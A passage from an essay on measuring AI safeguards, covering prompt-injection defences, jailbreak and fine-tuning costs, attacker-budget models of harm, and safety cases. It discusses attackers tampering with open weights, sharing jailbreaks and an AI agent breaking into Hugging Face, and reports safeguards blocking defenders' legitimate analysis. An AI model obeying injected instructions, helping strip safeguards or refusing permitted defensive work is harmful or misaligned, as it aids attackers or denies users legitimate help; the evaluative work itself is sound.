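Even for a single kind of access, the best balance can depend on what the model is for. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) showed this for defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model has to process, such as a web page or email. A model can avoid obeying a hidden instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. Most tests count both as successes, but leaving it out is fine in a summary and ruins a translation.

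The researchers built 1,168 examples to distinguish the two. In one, the model has to list the universities in a document, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the insertion, one that adds Stanford to its list has treated it as data, and one that omits Stanford has ignored it. Security is the share of insertions the model doesn't obey, and fidelity is the share it doesn't ignore.

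None of the 48 configurations tested did well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With a defence called SecAlign, the same model reached 99.3% security and 71.0% fidelity. In a weighted average of the two, the defended version scores higher than the undefended one only if security gets more than about a third of the weight.

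Hermon and colleagues derive the right balance from the cost of each mistake. If a suspicious passage has probability *α* of being an attack, removing it is the better choice when:

*α* > cost of losing harmless text ÷ (cost of losing harmless text + cost of obeying an attack)

Suppose that for a translator, losing a harmless sentence is nine times as bad as obeying a hidden instruction. The threshold is then 0.9, so the system should keep a passage with a 30% chance of being an attack. For an agent that makes payments, obeying an attack might be 99 times as bad as losing a harmless sentence. The threshold is then 0.01, so the system should remove the same passage. A more capable model might estimate *α* better, but whoever deploys it still has to decide how bad each error is.

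This finding concerns two sides of one kind of robustness, so it doesn't supply weights for tamper resistance or uplift. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and real systems have more options than keeping or deleting a passage. But the finding shows with real models that a single set of weights can favour the wrong system for a particular job.

Better training can sometimes remove the need to choose between two kinds of failure. The researchers used SecAlign to train a smaller Llama model to prefer treating insertions as data over ignoring them. On document editing, a task not included in this training, the share of insertions it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. The new version is better on both measures for that task, so a buyer can prefer it without knowing how much harm either failure does.

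### The weakest route

An attacker who has a model's weights can write jailbreaks or tamper with the model, and will probably choose whichever is cheaper, so the minimum suits this situation. On the dollar figures above, A costs $25 to break, because an attacker can fine-tune it for that amount instead of spending $63,000 on a jailbreak. B costs $1,000 and C $40.

Taking the minimum works only if the two scores are in the same units. A score of 0.50 for refusal robustness has to represent as much difficulty for the attacker as 0.50 for tamper resistance, or the lower score may not belong to the easier route. The minimum can also overstate the difficulty, since combining two attacks may be easier than relying on either alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for instance, were most vulnerable to an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the missing text.

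Low uplift doesn't belong in the minimum, because it describes what an attacker gains after getting through, not a route of attack. Suppose a fourth model, D, which was built to correct spelling, scores (0.05, 0.05, 1.00). It has almost no safeguards, but it can't help anyone make a weapon. Its minimum is 0.05, its product is 0.0025 and its equal-weight average is 0.37, so it comes last under all three rules. Only the average with a weight of 0.8 on low uplift puts it first, at 0.81.

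The US government has long used a minimum to rate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how this worked under the FIPS 140-2 standard. The standard covered 11 areas of design and implementation, and laboratories rated a module from level 1 to level 4 in the areas that had levels. The overall rating was the lowest of these levels, and the module also had to meet all the requirements in the remaining areas.

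A minimum makes sense here because someone who can read a key straight off a chip doesn't need to defeat the software. But the lowest rating may be in an area that hardly matters to a particular buyer. A module rated 3 in every area except physical security, where it is rated 1, gets an overall rating of 1. That would be a fair warning for a device in a public place, but too harsh for one in a guarded building.

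NIST warns that the overall rating is "not necessarily the most important rating" and lists the separate ratings on the certificate, so a buyer can check the areas that matter. The newer standard, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels for each of 11 areas, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*.

The newer programme also exempts products from protections they don't need. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), a module must reach at least level 1 in every area to get a certificate, but some areas can count as "not applicable". Physical security is one of them if the module consists only of software, since there is no device to protect. The manual specifies these exceptions, so a vendor can't declare a weak area irrelevant.

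An AI evaluator could make similar exceptions. Tamper resistance might not apply to a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, if the developer could show that the weights were secure. Refusal robustness might not apply to model D, if the evaluator had evidence that D gives attackers no useful help. The evaluator would then use uplift to decide whether the other two scores matter, instead of taking the minimum of all three.

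### A number published with its parts

People usually answer complaints about a single number by publishing its components as well. Computer security has tried this for years with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Each score comes with a vector string, a short code listing the values used to calculate it.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes the eight inputs to version 3 of the base score. Four cover how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and three cover the damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or services. The last covers whether the damage can cross a security boundary.

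The vector string is useful because very different flaws can have the same score. Under version 3, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a server's data scores 7.5, and so does one that lets anyone shut the server down. A clinic with confidential records might fix the first one sooner, and an emergency hotline the second, but neither could make that choice from the score alone.

Ties were also a problem in earlier versions of CVSS. A history of version 2 by CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the system, lists "multiplicative equations issues" and "many-to-one scoring issues" among the faults of the older formulas, and reports that vulnerabilities tended to bunch at a few scores. Products of safeguard scores would bunch near zero. If three scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all products fall below 0.07. Taking the cube root would spread the products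 out again but leave every tie in place.

Critics also object to how CVSS turns words into numbers. An analyst chooses a category for each input, and the formula assigns that category a value. In version 3, the value for attack vector is 0.85 if an attacker can exploit the flaw from anywhere on a network and 0.2 if the attacker needs physical access. The first is clearly worse, but the specification doesn't explain why it should count as 4.25 times as bad, or why one term in the formula is raised to the 15th power.

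Mell and colleagues agree that this kind of arithmetic is usually invalid, but argue that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. To check the ranking, they asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 types of flaw, which covered 90% of the flaws in the US national database. They then looked for the set of scores closest to the official ones that fully agreed with the experts' combined answers. The official scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

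That is good evidence that an odd-looking formula can reproduce expert opinion, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, and the test left out more than 2,400 rarer combinations of inputs. Version 4.0, covered in NIST's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, came out in November 2023 and calculates severity differently, so neither the criticism nor the defence applies directly to it.

The same test could work for a safeguard index. Specialists would compare pairs of profiles, and researchers would check whether the formula ranked them the same way. But the specialists would first have to agree on a threat model. Many would rank A above B for a hosted service, while most would rank B above A for a published model, so a formula fitted to a mixture of these judgments would represent neither opinion.

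Publishing the components also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. The details behind a CVSS score are available, but the score is easier to use. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", yet TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found too many organisations using the basic score to judge the risk a flaw posed to them.

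A dispute over a flaw in the software project curl shows why scores need context and why openness helps. *CVSS is dead to us*, a post by curl's developer on daniel.haxx.se, says the project's security team had rated the flaw low because exploiting it required special circumstances. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, which counts as critical. The developer could propose a correction because CISA keeps its data in a public repository. The post gives only the developer's side, but an outsider could not have challenged an unexplained score so directly.

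### Improving the score instead of the safeguards

A developer who wants a better score will look for the cheapest way to raise it, which is often to improve the filters. Suppose, for illustration, that raising refusal robustness by 0.1 with better filters costs $1 million, while raising tamper resistance by 0.1 by retraining the model costs $10 million.

C's developer wants to match B's equal-weight average of 0.60. It could spend $5 million on filters that raise refusal robustness from 0.20 to 0.70, or $50 million on raising tamper resistance from 0.15 to 0.65. Either would raise the average to 0.60, so the developer will buy the filters. C and B then have the same average, but C's tamper resistance is still 0.15.

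With the minimum, the developer would have to spend $38 million to raise both weak scores to 0.50 and match B. This directs money towards weaknesses. But the minimum depends only on the lowest score, so A's refusal robustness could fall from 0.95 to 0.10 without changing A's result. If A were a hosted model, that drop would remove nearly all its protection.

A score can also improve while something it leaves out gets worse, even if nobody intends to game it. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 49.1% of the insertions in Hermon and colleagues' tests and ignored 7.7%. SecAlign cut the share it obeyed to 0.7%, and another defence, DefensiveTokens, cut it to 1.9%. The two look almost equally good on security alone, but the model ignored 26.1% of insertions with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens. A developer who picked either one on its security score could therefore lose a lot of text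 that users wanted to keep.

Setting a floor for each property makes this kind of gaming harder. If every model needed at least 0.40 on all three scores before anyone calculated an average, A and C would both fail, and C's developer could not pass by buying filters alone. The evaluator could drop the tamper-resistance floor for a hosted model that doesn't offer fine-tuning. A would still fail because its low-uplift score is 0.30, and failing it seems too strict when the model is so hard to jailbreak.

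Floors also encourage developers to aim just above them, though a model at 0.39 is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.41. Floors would also fail the spelling corrector unless the evaluator exempted models that give attackers almost no help. With that exemption, a high enough low-uplift score would make up for any weakness in the other two scores, but strong refusals would never make up for weak tamper resistance in a published model. No average, product or minimum of the three scores can satisfy both rules.

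## A model that keeps the three properties separate

A calculation that starts from the attackers can follow both rules. Refusal robustness and tamper resistance enter it as the prices of different routes to a model's help, and uplift enters as what the attacker gets at the end of each route. For one harmful task and one way of releasing the model, the calculation has five steps:

1. List the people who might attempt the task and how much each would spend.
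2. List the routes open to them and what each costs. Users of a hosted model can try jailbreaks, and people with the weights can also tamper.
3. Estimate the uplift at the end of each route.
4. Assume that each attacker takes the most useful route they can afford.
5. Multiply each attacker's uplift by the severity of a success, and add up the results.

As a formula:

expected harm = sum over attackers of (uplift on the best affordable route × severity of a success)

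The uplift in this formula is the *U*₁ defined earlier, calculated separately for each attacker. Step 4 is also why the calculation differs from taking a minimum. The minimum corresponds to the cheapest route, but an attacker with more money may choose a more expensive one that gives better help.

The jailbreak prices could come from the dollar estimates that Timm and colleagues publish for each model and domain. The price of tampering has to include running the altered model as well as fine-tuning it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that Kimi K3's developer recommends running the model on at least 64 AI accelerators. Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating their severity because no agreed scale exists.

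### Two models, hosted and published

As an invented example, suppose 100 people want to carry out the same harmful task. Ninety will spend up to $100, and the other ten will spend up to $5,000.

Model A is knowledgeable and refuses well. It costs $2,000 to jailbreak and $20 to tamper with, and it adds four percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Model B costs $50 to jailbreak, but its developer filtered the training data, so it adds one point. Someone with B's weights could raise its knowledge to A's level for $10,000. The table shows the uplift, in percentage points, that an attacker can get with each budget.

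| Attacker's budget | A, hosted | A, open weights | B, hosted | B, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $5,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

When both models are hosted, only the ten better-funded attackers can afford to jailbreak A, which leads to 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 extra successes. All 100 can afford to jailbreak B, which leads to 100 × 0.01 = 1.0 extra successes. Once the weights are public, all 100 can afford the $20 needed to tamper with A, so its total rises to 4.0. B stays at 1.0 because no attacker has the $10,000 needed to tamper with it. If each success causes $1 million of damage, hosting A leads to $600,000 less damage than hosting B, but publishing A's weights leads to $3 million more than publishing B's.

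The ranking reverses even though neither model has changed. A weighted average would need different weights for the two cases, but here only the open routes differ.

The calculation also shows which improvements are worth making. Raising the price of jailbreaking the hosted A from $2,000 to $4,000 achieves nothing, because the same ten people can still afford it. Raising the price for the hosted B from $50 to $150 cuts B's total from 1.0 to 0.1 and makes it safer than A. Real budgets don't fall into two groups, so the total would change more gradually, but the benefit would still depend on how many attackers have budgets between the old price and the new one.

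### The uplift model in the example safety case

Clymer and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), worked out a more detailed calculation of this kind for hosted assistants. It is part of an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to find out what to measure and what threshold to set, so that test results could guide release decisions.

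The developer first chooses a threshold, *T*, for the expected harm the assistant adds, in units such as deaths or dollars of damage a year. This means turning the verbal risk levels in the company's safety policy into numbers. The rest of the method estimates whether the assistant stays below *T*. It measures the attacker's effort in time, whereas the A and B example measured it in money.

The first part of the model is the evasion-cost curve. Experts write a set of requests that represents the path to harm, and skilled testers try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The testers may reword requests, split them up or take them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unrestricted version would give). The results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time for each tester, and the developer combines these curves into one trend.

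Testers would make little progress if the developer kept closing their accounts, so in the main test the developer leaves the accounts open and adds time to a tester's total whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. All the testers should be more capable than the novices they stand in for. Their pay should depend on success, and they should own no shares in the company.

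The second ingredient is the time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success for someone who has spent a given amount of time on the project. Experts estimate one curve for people without the assistant and another for people with an unprotected version. The third ingredient is the "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how long people try before giving up. Only attempts that last more than two weeks count.

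With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, the risk is:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) describes how common attempts of length *t* are, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of all lengths.

The evasion-cost curve turns the unprotected time-cost curve into a protected one:

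*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

*Q* is the number of requests a day that a person would make of an unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. After *r* requests the person has got equally far in both cases, but with the safeguards it has taken *E*(*r*) longer. The assistant's uplift is the annual risk with the protected assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second of these prints the unprotected curve, evidently by mistake.)

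This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 people a year attempt the task, and 16 of them stop after 60 days and four after 150. Without safeguards, each would make three requests a day, the most that the paper's hypothetical developer expects a novice to benefit from. Getting past the safeguards adds half a day to each request. A person then needs 150 days to make the 180 requests they would otherwise make in 60, and in 60 days they make only as many requests as they otherwise would in 24.

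| Assistant | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 150 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 0.28 |
| Unprotected | 5% | 12% | 1.28 |
| Protected | 1.5% | 5% | 0.44 |

The unprotected assistant adds 1.00 success a year and the protected one adds 0.16. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the protected assistant adds $1.6 million of damage a year, which would be below a threshold of $2 million. These safeguards work because most people give up before they get far enough, although the knowledge is still obtainable.

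Clymer and colleagues give few numbers of their own and leave the settings for their curves to an interactive website. The paper's main numbers concern how fast a developer has to react. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and corrects the deployment within one month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold *T*. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross *T* after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, because attempts take so long. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days with a handful of answers, and the paper leaves that case open.

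The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes.
- People ask a protected assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
- They make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.

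Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that any error overstates the risk.

The safety case doesn't cover open weights, but the same equations can be applied to them. Tampering replaces the evasion time for every request with a single delay at the start. If removing the refusals takes two days, a 60-day attempt gets as far as 58 days with an unprotected model, and the uplift in the example returns to nearly 1.00. Filtering the training data would instead lower the unprotected curve, at least until someone restored the missing knowledge. Refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift therefore stay in separate parts of the calculation.

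### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Commey uses a model from welfare economics, which weighs benefits to society against harms, to work out when refusal training on an open-weight model is still worthwhile, given that tampering takes so little effort. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers strip out the default safeguards and lose nothing. Opportunistic attackers, who act only when it is easy, may give up when the downloaded model refuses. The same refusals also slow people who want to use the model for defence, such as finding flaws in their own software.

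Publishing a model with default safeguards is better than publishing it with minimal restrictions when:

(*δm* − *βfd* + *b*₁ − *b*₀) ÷ *ρ* + *I*₀ − *I*₁ > 0

The symbols, slightly simplified from Commey's, mean the following:

- *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and *δ* is the share of it that the safeguards deter.
- *βd* is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, and *f* is the share of this benefit that they lose to the safeguards.
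- *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the other yearly benefits of the model with and without safeguards.
- *ρ* is the discount rate. Dividing by it converts a steady yearly amount into a total value today.
- *I*₁ and *I*₀ are one-time losses, with and without safeguards, that arise because nobody can recall a published model.

If the other benefits and the one-time losses are the same either way, the condition simplifies to *δm* > *βfd*. The safeguards are then worth having if they prevent more harm from casual attackers than they cause by hindering defenders.

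Commey supplies illustrative values for everything except *β*. With *β* set to 1, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of misuse a year but also remove 0.20 units of defence and 0.06 of other benefits. At a discount rate of 0.35, the yearly surplus of about 0.13 has a present value of 0.37. The safeguards also reduce the one-time loss, which adds 0.14, for a total of 0.51. On these values, the safeguards are worthwhile if they deter more than about a third of opportunistic misuse. If there were only half as much misuse to deter, they would do slightly more harm than good.

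The fuller version of the model also considers keeping the AI model hosted, and giving it to selected defenders before publishing it. With the baseline values, giving defenders a 1.72-year head start ranks first, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards was best in 44% and hosting in 18%. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges tested. Hosting was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. The condition for safeguards to be worthwhile is therefore more useful than the rankings.

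It also exposes a weakness in the example with models A and B, which assumed that everyone who can afford an attack will carry it out. Suppose safeguards deter 62% (Commey's illustrative value for *δ*) of the ninety small spenders and none of the other ten. With open weights, A's total falls from 4.0 to about 1.8 and B's from 1.0 to 0.44, so B is still much safer to publish. But the hosted B also falls to 0.44, almost level with the hosted A at 0.4. A $20 tampering price can understate the protection if most casual attackers never look for the method.

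Evidence on how much safeguards burden defenders is mostly anecdotal. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, and the staff finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often safeguards block defenders in this way or how long it takes to get an exception.

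Developers can reduce the burden without removing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% across its products. That figure measures the drop in fallbacks, but not how much useful work the safeguards had prevented. For a complete comparison, a developer would sum the harm that attackers cause and the harm that defenders fail to prevent.

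### How far to trust the estimate

At first, most of the inputs would be expert guesses. For example, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model cyber risk by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. They scale the result by a multiplier for each kind of release. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a provider's interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. They describe all of these settings as their own assumptions.

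They calculate that access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, would have to fall to about 1.5% of public exposure to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. But that figure depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that estimate alone across its interval could put the added harm anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion a year.

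The finding that public access exceeds $1 billion holds across that whole range, so it is much more robust than the 1.5% figure. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

A developer can look for conclusions that hold across the plausible range of an uncertain estimate. In the first example, A is safer to host than B as long as fewer than a quarter of attackers can afford its $2,000 jailbreak, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the true share is 5% or 15%. If the plausible range included 25%, the developer couldn't rank the two models.

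**Attackers adapt and share what they find.** If someone posts A's jailbreak online for free, the extra successes from the hosted A rise from 0.4 to 4.0 until the developer fixes the weakness. B has a similar weakness, but no developer can fix it because the weights are open. Restoring B's knowledge costs $10,000, more than any single attacker in the example can spend, but two of the better-funded ones could pool their money. If they published the altered copy, all 100 people would get four percentage points of uplift from B. When an attack produces something people can copy, a developer should compare the cost of the attack with the most that any group willing to share the result would spend.

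A model can also create new attackers. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which describes a cyber risk model, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could raise either. Uplift understates the harm from new attackers. Suppose a person's chance of success is 2% without the model and 3% with it. The model adds one percentage point if that person would have tried anyway, but all three if they try only because the model exists.

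Attackers also switch between models. Brown and colleagues account for this by measuring misuse uplift relative to a weak model with no safeguards. Suppose a free model already gives everyone three percentage points of uplift. Hosted model A then adds only one point for each of ten people, or 0.1 extra successes, and B on its own adds nothing. These figures may be too low, since someone could get routine answers from the free model and jailbreak A only for the hardest questions. Testers would have to try the models together to find out.

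Better free models also keep coming out. In UK AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, which Commey cites, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones. Commey's illustrative settings give a sophisticated attacker a 61% chance of finding a substitute for a withheld model within a year. On that assumption, publishing A would raise such an attacker's expected uplift at one year by about 1.5 points instead of four. A casual attacker with no other source would still gain the full four points.

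Severe but rare harms are the hardest to include. If one success in 100 causes 10,000 times the usual damage, the average damage is about 101 times the usual, so almost the whole estimate depends on an event that experts have probably never seen. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a 2025 pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and forecasters assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey preceded Claude Mythos.

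Uncertainty about severity matters less for ranking two models than for checking one against a threshold. If every success is equally harmful, severity multiplies both models' totals by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But better-funded attackers may do more damage per success. In the example, if their successes are more than three times as harmful as other attackers', B becomes the safer model to host as well as to publish. If they are ten times as harmful, total harm is 4.0 for the hosted A and 1.9 for the hosted B, where 1 is the harm from one success by any other attacker.

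### What developers would need to publish

To fill in a table like the one for models A and B, a developer would need the model's uplift without safeguards, the price of each route, and the uplift that remains at several budgets. Each figure would have to cover one domain and one kind of access. The best sources are trials with people for the uplift figures and tests of attacks for the prices.

Reporting results before and after safeguards is a first step. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result can mislead without the other. They set out four combinations:

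| | Model refuses reliably | Model refuses poorly |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to host or publish | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe to host with restrictions, but not to publish | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Testing only the released version can miss a dangerous ability, as with the largest Llama model, and testing only the unprotected version can't show whether hosting the model would be safe. The table is too coarse for many decisions because it leaves out budgets. Model A's refusals hold up reliably against ninety of the attackers but poorly against the other ten. Bowen and colleagues also warn that tests of the protected version give only a lower bound on harm, since nobody can test every future jailbreak.

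They reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that few developers reported both results. OpenAI had compared the two versions of its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details on either version. A draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers did call for the comparison.

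Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same weights. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts.

The card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that they fired consistently throughout the cyber tests, so Fable's results would be nearly identical to the older model's. A person who doesn't attempt a jailbreak therefore gets help from Opus 4.8, while one who succeeds at a jailbreak gets something close to Mythos 5.1. The card gives no figure for the resources a successful jailbreak requires. It describes jailbreaking only as "extremely difficult, though not impossible",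 which is hard to compare with an attacker's budget.

For biology, testers generally used an earlier version of the model with its refusals removed. Experts rated the uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. This is a useful measure of uplift without safeguards, but it applies to experts, and nobody can convert a 2 into a change in a novice's chance of success.

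Anthropic's other cards from 2026 are uneven in the same way. The June card for Mythos 5 concludes that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The July card for Claude Opus 5 does report results for both the version without refusals and the fully trained version, on online influence campaigns. According to Anthropic, the version without refusals fell well short of running a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

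OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published before GPT-6 Astra's release, also reports results for both hacking capability and safeguards. The hacking results come from a special access programme, and OpenAI states that they don't describe the default product. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The announcement doesn't say how much time and money an attacker would need, and a refusal rate is a poor substitute. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average with Astra, compared with two or three with the older model. Twelve tries take almost no time or money. But if the same 8.5% of requests always got through and the rest never did, retrying wouldn't help. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, which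 could stop a persistent attacker long before the twelfth try. To measure what a jailbreak takes, OpenAI would have to let testers keep trying under those account controls and record the time and money spent on each success.
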